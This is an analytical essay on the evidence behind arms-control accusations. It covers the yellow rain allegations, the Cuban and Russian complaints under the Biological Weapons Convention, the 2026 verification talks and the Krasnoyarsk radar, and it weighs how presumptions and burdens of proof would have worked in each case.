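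Much of the testimony came from poorly conducted interviews. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how a US Army medical team questioned refugees in October 1979. The team's Hmong interpreters picked only people who said they had witnessed an attack, which left out anyone who might have contradicted them. The questionnaire opened with "How was your health prior to this incident?" The refugees also had a reason to oblige, since many saw cooperation as a way to get asylum in the West. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin later reviewed the records of 217 interviews and found that only 8 percent of respondents had reported bloody vomiting and five people had described the full set of symptoms in Haig's written report to Congress.

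In November 1983 the State and Defense Departments sent a more careful team, which reinterviewed some of the same people and questioned their neighbours. One man who had said he saw attacks on a village now said others had told him about them. Another described gas attacks in front of a group but denied them when interviewed alone. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly occurred, said he had never experienced one. The team also investigated 36 suspected attacks between December 1983 and June 1984 and found medical confirmation for none of them. It did not accuse the refugees of lying, but it thought their stories needed outside support. The government never publicly acknowledged the team's conclusions, and Meselson and Robinson learned of them from declassified telegrams.

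The UN had even less evidence. In December 1980 the General Assembly voted by 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to investigate the alleged attacks, and an Egyptian major general, Ezmat Ezz, led the group of experts. Laos and Vietnam would not let the group visit the sites, so it could only interview refugees. In December 1982 the experts reported that they could not call the allegations proven, but also "could not disregard the circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use" of some toxic chemical.

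### Toxins that other laboratories could not find

Nearly all the positive tests came from Chester Mirocha's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. In 1981 he found three trichothecene mycotoxins on leaves and stems from Cambodia, and none on a comparison sample from outside the alleged attack zone. Joseph Rosen of Rutgers University found trichothecenes in a yellow powder that the television network ABC had obtained in a refugee camp. In all, Tucker counts positive results in six samples of material such as plants and powder, and in the blood, urine or tissue of 20 people.

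Other laboratories could not reproduce these results. The US Army's chemical laboratory in Maryland tested 251 samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 50 such samples or in about 20 samples of blood and urine. Swedish and French laboratories found none either. The Army and Porton Down also tested portions of the sample in which Minnesota had measured its highest level, 143 parts per million of the toxin T-2. Both found none, although their instruments could detect a few parts per million.

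Defenders of the charge replied that the toxins had decayed before the later tests. One US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappeared from the surface of leaves in less than a week. But the Minnesota laboratory received its strongest sample seven months after the alleged attack, so rapid decay would make the original result harder to believe. The blood tests have a similar problem, because refugees usually took weeks to reach Thailand, and in an Army experiment on monkeys, a blood test for the toxin's main breakdown product was useful for only about six hours after exposure. Meselson and Robinson suspect contamination, because the Minnesota laboratory had been handling the same toxins in much larger amounts for years.

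In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down examined some yellow rain under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. American officials said the Soviets must have added pollen to carry the toxin into the lungs, and one analyst called it "a very clever, clever mixture". Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, doubted this. The pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf. In April 1983 Meselson and a colleague described the spots by telephone to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. He recognised them as bee droppings.

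Nobody yet knew whether Asian honeybees produced droppings in such quantities all at once. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, watched it happen near Chiang Mai. Huge numbers of bees left their nests, flew too high to be seen easily, and covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots within a few minutes. The pollen grains in the ABC sample were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Hmong refugees who said they had witnessed attacks identified bee droppings on leaves as the poison. In 1976 some Chinese villagers had also mistaken a shower of bee droppings, which they too called yellow rain, for poison from aircraft.

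The United States did not withdraw the charge. In 1984, President Reagan included it in his first report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations, and the administration was still repeating it in 1987 (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, *Yellow Rain*, 1987).

### The case that defenders still make

Three of the American analysts who had worked on the original assessment still stood by it when Tucker wrote in 2001. Katz and Singer (2007) give the most systematic defence in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain*, based on 8,529 pages of declassified documents. They argue that bees cannot account for the sick and dead, the 69 attacks reported in Afghanistan, or the sprays that were not yellow. They trust the early testimony more than the later testimony because refugees had not yet learned what they could gain by claiming to be victims. They also found that more than 60 percent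 of the reports from 1979 to 1982 fitted other intelligence, such as known battles and flight paths. They conclude that someone used lethal chemicals or toxins, but that nobody can now identify the substance, the purpose or the source.

The match with battles and flight paths is weaker evidence than it seems. Vietnamese and Lao forces were attacking these people from the air, so their reports would match the flights whether or not the aircraft carried poison. Robert Gates admitted at his 1991 confirmation hearing as CIA director that the agency's allegation about Afghanistan had been false. Katz and Singer scored each type of evidence for reliability and acknowledge that an analyst's bias could greatly affect the scores. They had checked the method on Sverdlovsk, Sherlock Holmes stories and episodes of *Law & Order*, which all have known answers.

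The sources also contradict each other about the test results. Katz and Singer write that laboratories tested samples from 146 alleged victims, that 26 were positive, and that every comparison sample was negative. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 report from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, the source of most of the declassified papers. It lists 146 people as controls, meaning people not alleged to have been attacked, and 24 of them as positive. One account has probably mislabelled the group. If the positives were controls, the blood tests are not evidence of an attack.

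The remaining claim is much smaller than Haig's. Tucker thinks the Vietnamese and Lao forces may have used some unidentified chemical, and Meselson and Robinson accept that these forces used riot-control agents such as tear gas. Neither shows that the Soviet Union made mycotoxins or supplied them to anyone.

### What a presumption would have done in 1982

Suppose the Biological Weapons Convention had contained a rebuttable presumption that a banned programme was responsible whenever anthrax killed people near a military laboratory and the government kept independent investigators out. For Sverdlovsk, the result would have depended on the type of presumption. Under Thayer's version, which requires only some evidence to rebut, the journal articles about tainted meat would probably have been enough. Under Morgan's version, the Soviet Union would have had to show that meat was the more probable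 cause. Its own pathologists had found that the victims had inhaled the spores, so it could not have done this honestly and would rightly have lost.

Even Morgan's version would have been reasonably fair to an innocent government in the same position. If meat had caused the epidemic, the government could have opened the autopsy records and let outsiders interview the patients' families. But the presumption would have covered both the claim that the deaths were caused by the laboratory and the claim that the laboratory was part of a weapons programme. A government that had accidentally released spores while making a legal vaccine would also have needed to open the laboratory's files, including any military secrets in them.

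Under a similar rule for yellow rain, the basic fact would have been witness reports and a refusal of access. The American reports listed some 400 alleged attacks over seven years, all outside the Soviet Union, which would have had to prove that none of them involved its toxins. Laos and Vietnam were the governments refusing access, and it is unclear how much the Soviet Union could have done about that. It made matters worse with its own explanation, which scientists thought far-fetched. Soviet officials claimed that American defoliants had caused elephant grass to spread in Vietnam, that toxic moulds had flourished on the grass, and that the wind had carried them to Laos and Cambodia. A decision at the end of 1982, several months before Seeley recognised the bee droppings, would almost certainly have gone against the Soviet Union, and the accusation would probably have been false.

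A judge who relied on the plausibility of the Soviet explanations would have got both cases wrong. The government had a plausible story about the Sverdlovsk deaths, which it had caused, and an absurd one about the yellow rain attacks, which probably never took place. A guilty state knows which facts its story has to fit, while an innocent one may not know what happened, especially abroad, and may resort to propaganda.

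Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official whom Tucker quotes, concedes that the yellow rain evidence may have been too weak to "convict", but thinks it still justified a public expression of concern because waiting for proof would have put thousands of lives at risk. Tucker would accept a preponderance of the evidence for voicing concern or requesting an inspection, but would want something close to the criminal standard before other states impose sanctions. This division is sensible, but Haig went well beyond voicing concern when he named the poison and the supplier on the basis of tests that no second laboratory had confirmed. Tucker adds that any remaining uncertainty should come from the limits of careful methods, not from careless work.

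### Custody, controls and a second laboratory

Three ordinary precautions would have exposed the weakness of the yellow rain samples much earlier. One is a *chain of custody*, a record of everyone who has held a sample since its collection, which helps others rule out tampering. Most of the yellow rain samples had no such record, because refugees collected them and gave them to relief workers or American officials. The Sverdlovsk evidence also had an imperfect chain of custody, since the list of the dead came from KGB files. But the team could compare the list with gravestones, autopsy notes and families' memories, and there was no obvious way to falsify all of these consistently.

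Controls are samples from people or places that the alleged attack did not touch. If they contain the toxin too, its presence in victims proves little. In 1982 Canadian scientists found trichothecenes in the blood of 5 out of 270 Thais who had not reported any attack. The American government said its own controls were clean, but it had not checked whether the people in them ate the same food as the supposed victims, who might have eaten the toxins in mouldy grain. At Sverdlovsk, the wind readings for the rest of April served as a kind of control, because the match on 2 April would have meant little if the wind had often blown along the same line.

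Independent replication was the most decisive precaution and the cheapest. The United States could have split the first samples between two laboratories before Haig spoke. It made a similar mistake in August 1998, when it bombed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. The evidence it released was mainly one soil sample containing a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX. Tucker notes that no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, there were no control samples, and nobody had verified the chain of custody.

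A treaty could require all three precautions before any presumption applies. Such a rule would have stopped the yellow rain accusation, but it would also have delayed the Sverdlovsk accusation until the 1990s, because the tissue samples were in the Soviet Union. The wind data came from an archive in Colorado, but outsiders lacked a list of the victims and where they had been, which they could get only by going to the city.

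The UN tried to make such visits easier. In December 1982, the month its experts reported on yellow rain, the General Assembly adopted resolution 37/98 D, which asked the Secretary-General to investigate future allegations with the help of qualified experts. Resolution 42/37 C of 1987 confirmed that any member state could request an investigation into the possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. These resolutions are the origin of the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which still exists. Its experts need the consent of the state whose territory they want to visit, so Laos and Vietnam could have kept them out as well. The mechanism also covers only the use of such weapons, so it would not have applied to an accident at a secret laboratory. In that case, an accuser had only the Convention's own complaint articles.

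## Cuba 1997 and Russia 2022: formal complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention

Only two governments have brought a charge before a formal meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop pests on the island from an aircraft. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Neither meeting found a breach or cleared the accused.

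### From a consultation to the Security Council

Article V of the Convention obliges the parties to consult one another and to cooperate in solving "any problems" with its aims or application. It contains no procedure. The parties added one at their review conferences, which they hold about every five years. The Trench (2022), a website founded by the disarmament specialist Jean Pascal Zanders, traces how this happened. In 1980 the parties agreed on the idea of a consultative meeting of experts, and in 1986 and 1991 they worked out the details. An accuser can now take these steps:

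1. It asks the other state for an explanation, directly or together with other states involved. This step is optional.
2. It asks the treaty's depositaries (Russia, Britain and the United States) to call a formal consultative meeting of all parties. They must hold a planning meeting within 30 days and open the formal meeting within 60.
3. The meeting hears both sides. Any party may also request specialist help through the United Nations, and UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) points out that such a request does not risk a veto in the Security Council.
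4. Under Article VI, it complains to the Security Council. The complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". If the Council opens an investigation, the parties must cooperate with it.

During the consultations, the accused state has a burden of production that the accuser does not. The review conferences have repeatedly declared that an accused state should give a specific and timely response, and according to The Trench, their decisions create an obligation to respond. In the Lieber Institute's *Russia's Allegations of U.S. Biological Warfare in Ukraine* (2022), Robert Lawless, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, writes that Article V gave Russia a forum for its complaints without formally requiring it to support them.

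Article VI places a burden of production on the accuser, who should submit "all possible evidence" with a complaint, but it sets no standard of proof. Neither Article V nor Article VI assigns the burden of proof. The parties have never defined what counts as evidence or agreed how the Security Council should investigate a complaint.

### Why nobody inspects

The Convention has no inspectors and no organisation that could employ them. One reason is that inspectors might not be able to tell a banned purpose from a permitted one. Article I does not mention research, and it lets states develop and produce germs and toxins for peaceful purposes. Article X encourages them to share equipment and knowledge for such work.

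In the 1990s the parties began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty that would have created a legally binding verification system. The United States blocked the draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025) reports that American delegates have since expressed interest in resuming them. Russian delegates nevertheless cite the American position as a sign that the United States wants to keep hiding illegal work. This adverse inference is weak because a state whose only secrets were legal could also have rejected the protocol.

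The Convention instead has a system of annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, in which states describe their biological facilities and activities, but nobody checks whether the declarations are accurate. CBW Events (2025), a reporting service run by Richard Guthrie, counted 117 declarations in 2025, a record for the sixth year running.

### Cuba and the smoke generator

On 21 October 1996 an American anti-drug aircraft flew over Cuba with permission, on its way from Florida to Colombia via Grand Cayman. On 18 December officials in Matanzas province noticed an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-damaging insect, which soon spread around the island. Cuba concluded that the aircraft had released the insects and asked the United States on 26 December to clarify what the aircraft had been doing. The United States replied in February that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner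 flying below him and had used his smoke generator to mark his position.

Cuba did not believe this and took the matter to the UN Secretary-General in April and the UN Disarmament Commission in May. The State Department dismissed the charge as "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba asked Russia to call a consultative meeting. Some governments, including the United States, doubted whether the Convention covered insects. A British draft of 1969 had mentioned harm by "infection or infestation", but the final treaty does not specify how a biological weapon has to work. These governments agreed to hear the complaint without settling the question.

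The meeting opened in Geneva on 25 August 1997 under Ian Soutar, a British ambassador. Seventy-five parties attended (Quinn 2022, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*). Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their case, followed by further statements and comments from other states. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already provided the facts, and the meeting took no action on the request.

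Several delegations thought the issues too technical to decide immediately, so the meeting invited written assessments, including from national experts, by 27 September. UNIDIR counts thirteen states that sent one, and The Trench counts twelve. Several wrote that Cuba had not substantiated the charge or that nothing linked the aircraft to the insects. Others remained unconvinced or found it hard to draw conclusions in the time available. Cuba and the United States could then comment on the assessments. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all parties that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", citing the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, among other reasons.

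Cuba's case rested mainly on timing. An aircraft had released something over the island, and a new pest appeared two months later. The American explanation that the aircraft had released smoke met a burden of production, and would have won the case under Thayer's version of a rebuttable presumption. Under Morgan's version, the United States would have had to show that smoke was the more probable explanation. It might have managed this, but it made little effort to do so. The Trench notes that the American presentation did not address whether the aircraft's equipment could have dispersed insects or their eggs, and that Cuba does not seem to have pressed the point. The United States also did not ask for an independent genetic analysis, which might have indicated where the insects came from and whether they were already present elsewhere in the Caribbean.

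The lack of a conclusion was partly a choice, because the parties had the right to ask for specialist help, for example from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and none of them did. Soutar instead concluded that the experience showed how important it was to finish the protocol.

Cuba did not take its complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. UNIDIR considers the process a procedural success because both sides were heard, and according to The Trench, it worked as a way to manage a conflict. But it worked only because Cuba was willing to drop the matter.

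### Russia's case against the laboratories in Ukraine

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme to destroy or secure weapons, materials and expertise in the successor states. Russia benefited from it for many years. In Ukraine the programme supported 46 biological facilities, which monitored diseases and developed diagnostic tests and treatments. Russia claimed that the facilities were part of a military programme, and repeated this claim more forcefully after it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

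Russia first went to the Security Council, on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. A briefing paper published that September, *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), calls this a "reversed logic", because governments generally see consultation as a step before going to the Council. On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note with questions. The United States replied ten days later that the note contained assertions and no actual questions. Russia did not regard this as a substantive answer, and on 29 June it requested a consultative meeting.

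UN disarmament officials told the Council each time that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia correctly objected that the officials relied on declarations from the accused states and could not verify them. The officials themselves said that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, so their statements were only weak evidence that Ukraine was complying. But the UN's inability to investigate was not evidence that Ukraine was violating the Convention.

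The consultative meeting opened on 26 August and heard the case in Geneva from 5 to 9 September. Lentzos recounts in *Biological weapon allegations* that Russia submitted lists of questions to Ukraine and the United States and concentrated on four subjects: germ collections in Ukrainian laboratories, American funding, a drone and a patent. The British ambassador, Aidan Liddle, presented his experts' analysis of several of these claims in a speech that the British government published as *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*.

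Russia's evidence on the collections was a 2018 report on the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Research Institute in Odesa, which listed 422 "storage units" of cholera and 32 of anthrax. Russia argued that Ukraine had not had mass outbreaks of these diseases in recent years and therefore had no peaceful need for so many samples. Liddle replied that "storage unit" was ambiguous. He cited research showing 32 incidents of anthrax in Ukraine between 1997 and 2022 and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995. He said laboratories also keep such collections to prepare for future outbreaks and to take part in international research.

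Russia also presented a research proposal on bird flu in wild birds and a slide on infections in bats. It said the Americans were studying how to use these animals to deliver weapons. The British experts found nothing in the documents to support this, and Liddle pointed out that scientists in many countries, including Russia, do similar research.

The evidence about the drone weakened Russia's case. Russia claimed that Ukraine had asked about fitting a Turkish drone with equipment to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and offered a letter from the manufacturer, Baykar, as proof. According to Liddle, Baykar had written on the document that its drones could not do this. Russia had also found drones with 30-litre tanks in Ukraine, but they appeared to be Chinese agricultural models.

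The patent, issued in the United States in 2015, described an unmanned aircraft that could release infected mosquitoes. Russia argued that the device must have been developed, because American law requires inventors to describe a device exhaustively to patent it. But an inventor can describe a device that nobody has built. Sundelson and colleagues add that an American patent does not make it legal to produce or use the invention.

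Britain was not a neutral expert, since it was supporting Ukraine in the war, but most of its objections concerned what Russia's own documents showed, so other delegations could check them. The reply about the germ collections is the least conclusive, because it shows that the samples had plausible peaceful uses, not that Ukraine used them only for those. Still, having such a collection is a poor basic fact for a presumption, because the presumption would also cast suspicion on many other countries that study anthrax or cholera.

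Russia also treated precautions as evidence of guilt. Soon after the invasion, it said that Ukrainian laboratories were destroying pathogens to hide illegal work. According to The Trench, the scientists were following World Health Organization advice to prevent an accidental release during the fighting. Destroying evidence would normally support an adverse inference, but here Russia's own invasion had given the laboratories an obvious innocent reason to do it.

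### How the other states responded

Only 89 parties attended, fewer than half of the membership, along with Syria, which had signed but not ratified the Convention. The meeting was private, but states could publish their papers, and more than 70 are available. Lentzos used them and other public statements to sort the responses:

| Position in September 2022 | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Accused the United States and Ukraine of a violation | 1 (Russia) |
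| Supported Russia's use of the procedure and said that questions remained | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations, besides the two accused states | 42 |
| Supported the Convention and its procedures without taking sides | 12 |
| Attended but made no public statement | 25 |

Many reports counted 35 states for the United States and seven for Russia. Lentzos warns that this could mislead people into thinking that seven governments had endorsed Russia's charge, when no other state had. Even Iran, one of the eight states in the second group, only defended Russia's right to call the meeting and suggested that the United States provide clarifications.

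The meeting ended without a consensus. The Trench argues that the meeting's design is flawed because consensus on a breach requires both the accuser and the accused to agree. The rules of procedure allow a vote by special majority if a 48-hour delay brings no agreement. Zanders would have the parties commit in advance to accept the result. But he concedes that a vote would be a collective judgement, not a statement of fact. Governments would take their alliances into account, as they did in September, when most of the states that rejected Russia's charge did so in a joint European Union statement.

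### The vote on 2 November 2022

On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint ever made under Article VI. Its letter to the Security Council came with some 300 pages of material and a draft resolution. The draft would have created a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to report by 30 November. It did not specify who would lead the commission, how the commission would gather new information or whether it could visit the laboratories. Mexico's delegate called it unrealistic to expect a report with recommendations within 28 days.

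On 2 November the draft received two of the nine votes it needed, from China and Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten non-permanent members abstained.

The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* takes the Council president's wording in announcing the result as a sign that the vote was procedural, which would mean vetoes did not count. But the draft had too little support to pass either way, so it remains untested whether a permanent member can veto an Article VI investigation of its own conduct.

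It is also hard to tell from the abstentions what members thought of the evidence. Lentzos concludes from the UN's summary and eight explanations of vote that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence, but this probably overstates their agreement. Six days earlier, Gabon had said that the Council should take the allegations seriously and set up an investigation, and Kenya, Ghana and India had been noncommittal. According to The Trench, several members did not oppose an investigation in principle but had asked for a clear mandate and working methods, partly to avoid setting a bad precedent. Russia reportedly ignored the suggestion.

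The quality of the evidence did matter, however. Russia submitted the same material that had failed to persuade the consultative meeting a few weeks earlier. Several non-permanent members said after the vote that a complainant should not simply resubmit evidence that another formal body had found unconvincing. The Trench interprets this as a new expectation that a state which has failed under Article V must bring substantial additional evidence under Article VI. That would give the words "all possible evidence" more meaning. In an article published in December, Lawless suggested that Russia might avoid Article VI because it could not meet the evidentiary burden. Russia had already lodged its Article VI complaint by then, but he was right to expect that the burden would be a problem.

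A further difficulty was that Russian forces had collected some of the material in laboratories in occupied Ukraine. Like the mines that Britain swept from Albanian waters, it was evidence that the accuser had obtained by breaking international law. But the mines had been in the channel for anyone to find, and only their origin was unknown. A document or sample that an invading army takes from a laboratory is much weaker evidence, because nobody outside that army can say where it has been.

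### Is an unanswered question evidence?

At the Convention's Ninth Review Conference in December 2022, the Russian delegation answered critics by arguing that the lack of consensus "means only one thing", that Russia's claims persisted and had to be resolved. China argued for the investigation without endorsing the charge. It said that Russia's questions "were not fully answered" and that the request was therefore reasonable.

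This argument has some merit. The accused state has the records, and the review conferences have told it to respond. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice did not allow Albania to reply simply that it knew nothing. If a government refuses to answer a specific question about a specific laboratory, others have some reason to worry. China's version is easier to defend because it treats an open question as grounds for investigating, and a competent investigation would produce new evidence.

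But Albania had to explain itself only after Britain had shown that someone had laid mines off its coast. Russia could point to no outbreak, release or weapon. It had shown only that Ukraine kept germs, studied animal diseases and accepted American money, all of which the Convention allows. An unanswered question is weak evidence of a violation when the accuser has not proved anything suspicious.

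It also matters who decides whether a question has been answered. The United States and Ukraine gave detailed technical presentations in September, and Liddle called their response exhaustive. Russia maintained that they had left most of its questions open. According to the American delegation, Russia had circulated a draft on the meeting's outcome before either accused country had spoken. If so, no answer could have satisfied Russia. The claim comes from an accused state, but the other delegations could tell whether it was true.

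An accuser can also write a question about another of the 46 facilities in a few minutes, while the accused needs records and experts to answer it. The number of open questions will therefore depend mostly on how long the accuser keeps asking. An innocent state would accumulate them as quickly as a guilty one, so they would not help tell the two apart. If open questions nevertheless shifted the burden of proof, any government could make another prove its innocence just by refusing to be satisfied.

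Opening the laboratories may not settle the dispute either. Russia had long made similar accusations about the Richard Lugar Center, an American-funded laboratory in Georgia. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect it. Specialists and diplomats from 17 countries came and dismissed the allegations, but Russia declined the invitation because such visits have no formal status under the Convention. In 2022 its delegates claimed that Western countries had "programmed" the visits in advance. Russia has also rejected international inspectors' findings on chemical weapons use in Syria, even though the chemical weapons treaty provides for verification.

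Inspectors in Ukraine might not have convinced Russia, but they would have given the governments that took no side better evidence than two contradictory sets of claims. The twelve states that neither supported nor rejected the charge told the September meeting that a verification procedure would resolve the questions Russia was raising.

The Trench proposes a rule against repetition, under which a state could not base an Article VI complaint on evidence that another formal body had already found insufficient. This rule would have stopped Russia's complaint in October. But a formal body can be wrong, and true accusations sometimes take years to prove, as the American charge about Sverdlovsk did. The rule should therefore bar only the old evidence, so that a state could repeat an accusation if it had new evidence.

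A treaty could also let silence count against the accused under narrower conditions. The accuser would first have to prove a suspicious basic fact. It would then have to ask about records that a compliant state would normally have, the test the International Court of Justice used for Congo's missing papers in *Diallo*. Finally, someone other than the accuser would have to judge whether the answer was adequate. This third condition is the hardest for the Biological Weapons Convention to meet, since it has no body that could judge the answer.

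### What the accusations did to later meetings

Russia repeated its allegations at the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022. Sundelson and colleagues studied the effects. One researcher listened to every public recording of the conference and logged each statement about the allegations or related proposals and procedures. She also used the recordings and official documents to trace how the allegations affected the outcome. Two researchers then independently coded the Russian delegation's statements to identify how it presented its case, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

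The allegations took up 185 minutes, or 5.5 percent of the recorded time. Russia spoke for 83.5 of these minutes, and other delegations and the chair spoke for the rest. Statements that treated the charge as legitimate, all from Russia and China, lasted 49 minutes, and statements that rejected it lasted 45. Most of the rebuttals were very short and gave no reasons, because many delegations felt that the September meeting had dealt with the matter. Sundelson and colleagues doubt that these rebuttals persuaded anyone, since earlier research suggests that detailed refutations work better than bare denials. The accused state must therefore choose between a short reply that looks evasive and a long one that uses up the conference's time.

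The loss of three hours out of fifteen days mattered less than the damage to the conference's results. Review conferences normally adopt a declaration on how the parties have carried out each article. Russia insisted that the passages on Articles V and VI state that its concerns remained unresolved. The United States, Ukraine and others wanted them to record only that Russia had invoked the articles. Decisions require consensus, and the president eventually dropped the entire declaration, including the parts unrelated to Ukraine.

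Russia also used its allegations to push other subjects aside. Panama proposed that the parties consider gender in carrying out the Convention, and France, Senegal and Togo proposed an online platform for biosafety and biosecurity. Russian delegates replied that the alleged violations were more urgent, and the parties adopted neither proposal. When NATO's representative began to criticise Russian disinformation, Russia interrupted on a point of order and questioned whether international organisations had the right to speak. The organisations that had not yet spoken lost their turn. The dispute resumed at the 2023 annual meeting, which stalled when Russia refused to accept rules of procedure that let international organisations and private groups make oral statements.

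The allegations made even sensible proposals harder to discuss. The Convention has no procedure for investigating complaints under Article VI, and Russia suggested one. It also suggested a form on which states would declare their biological activities abroad. Other delegations would appear to concede that the allegations had merit if they accepted these ideas, but rejecting them would make agreement on other subjects less likely.

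The coding identified five recurring themes in Russia's statements. Its delegates contrasted a constructive Russia with destructive opponents, described the dispute as one between the West and everyone else, linked their charge to the popular demand for verification, gave extensive technical detail, and insisted that the matter was unresolved. Calling it unresolved gave them a reason to raise it again at any future meeting, and on the final day they announced that they would.

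Sundelson and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. Six of the 30 scheduled sessions were wholly or partly closed, and nobody recorded the informal talks, so the true time was probably higher. Only one person measured the time and traced the outcomes. The study also cannot separate the effect of the allegations from that of the war, and Russia might have interrupted NATO's representative regardless of the topic. The Convention's members also had trouble reaching agreement before Russia made its complaint. Their 2001 review conference failed, and the one in 2016 left problems that a special meeting had to fix the following year. The link with the lost declaration is the best supported finding, because the dispute was about the wording of particular paragraphs.

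### The talks on verification in 2026

The conference did create a working group on strengthening the Convention, with compliance and verification on its agenda, which had seemed out of reach since 2001. The group works by consensus and must report to the next review conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the draft report, with objections mainly from Iran and Russia.

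By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed to 93.5 percent of the text, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The section on verification was nearly complete, but the paragraphs that delegates were finishing list possible topics for future discussions of verification and would not establish inspections. Even so, the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties.

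All of this agreement is provisional, because no paragraph binds anyone until the parties accept the whole report. A dispute about something else could therefore block the part on verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that states remain deeply divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement. At the same session, Russia pressed the group to consider its proposal for declarations about military laboratories abroad.

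## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile: asking the accused to show compliance

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 included some limits that satellites could check. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade it, and six years later the Soviet Union admitted it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. That charge relied on secret intelligence about test flights, and Russia denied it throughout. The treaty ended in 2019.

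### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each side could protect two sites, and from 1974 only one. The United States wanted this limit mainly because it believed neither side would be tempted to strike first if both remained open to retaliation. The negotiators were particularly concerned about large phased-array radars, which can track missiles at long range. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, explain that a country could stockpile launchers and interceptors in secret, but the radars for a nationwide defence took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles,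 but it cannot follow them across the country and guide interceptors towards them.

Under this rule, an accuser did not have to prove that the other side was planning a nationwide defence. But the treaty exempted large radars for tracking objects in space. The United States had asked for the right to approve such radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet Union had refused both. Even advance notice would have forced the Soviet Union to commit to a radar's purpose before building it.

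In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Its receiver building grew to about 270 feet (82 metres) high. The site was over 700 kilometres from the nearest border, to the south, and the radar faced northeast across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said that the radar would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance until it was working. It also suggested a definition of the country's periphery that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

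The radar's location and direction were evidence that it was an early-warning radar, and they would also have made such a radar illegal. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet network for detecting a missile attack. Its design, location and direction were all poorly suited to tracking satellites, which the Soviets said was its purpose. Even critics of President Reagan's policy on Soviet compliance found this explanation unconvincing.

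From 1985 the Reagan administration also made a wider charge, suggesting in reports to Congress that the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory. Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for guiding interceptors. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, consider the radar unsuitable for that role and doubt that the violation mattered militarily. They also point out that the accusation helped Reagan defend his Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a nationwide American missile defence that was itself incompatible with the treaty. NATO allies accepted that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the wider charge. They were right to separate the two, because satellite images could show the radar's location but not how the Soviet leadership planned to use it.

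### How the Soviet Union came to admit the breach

In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of the US Congress tour the unfinished radar, hoping to show that it was meant for tracking objects in space. The visitors found it equally ill-suited to that task and to guiding interceptors, and concluded that it was an early-warning radar. Their tour weakened both the Soviet defence and the most alarming American claim. The visitors could test both because they could inspect the relevant features of the radar, which were its location, orientation and design.

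According to Koch and colleagues, the visitors thought construction was at too early a stage to count as a violation. That reading would have defeated the rule's purpose, which was to catch such radars years before anyone could use them.

In the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance questions, Soviet representatives had to concede that the radar would be poor at tracking objects in space. The Los Angeles Times suggested in *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* that the tour might have been a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so.

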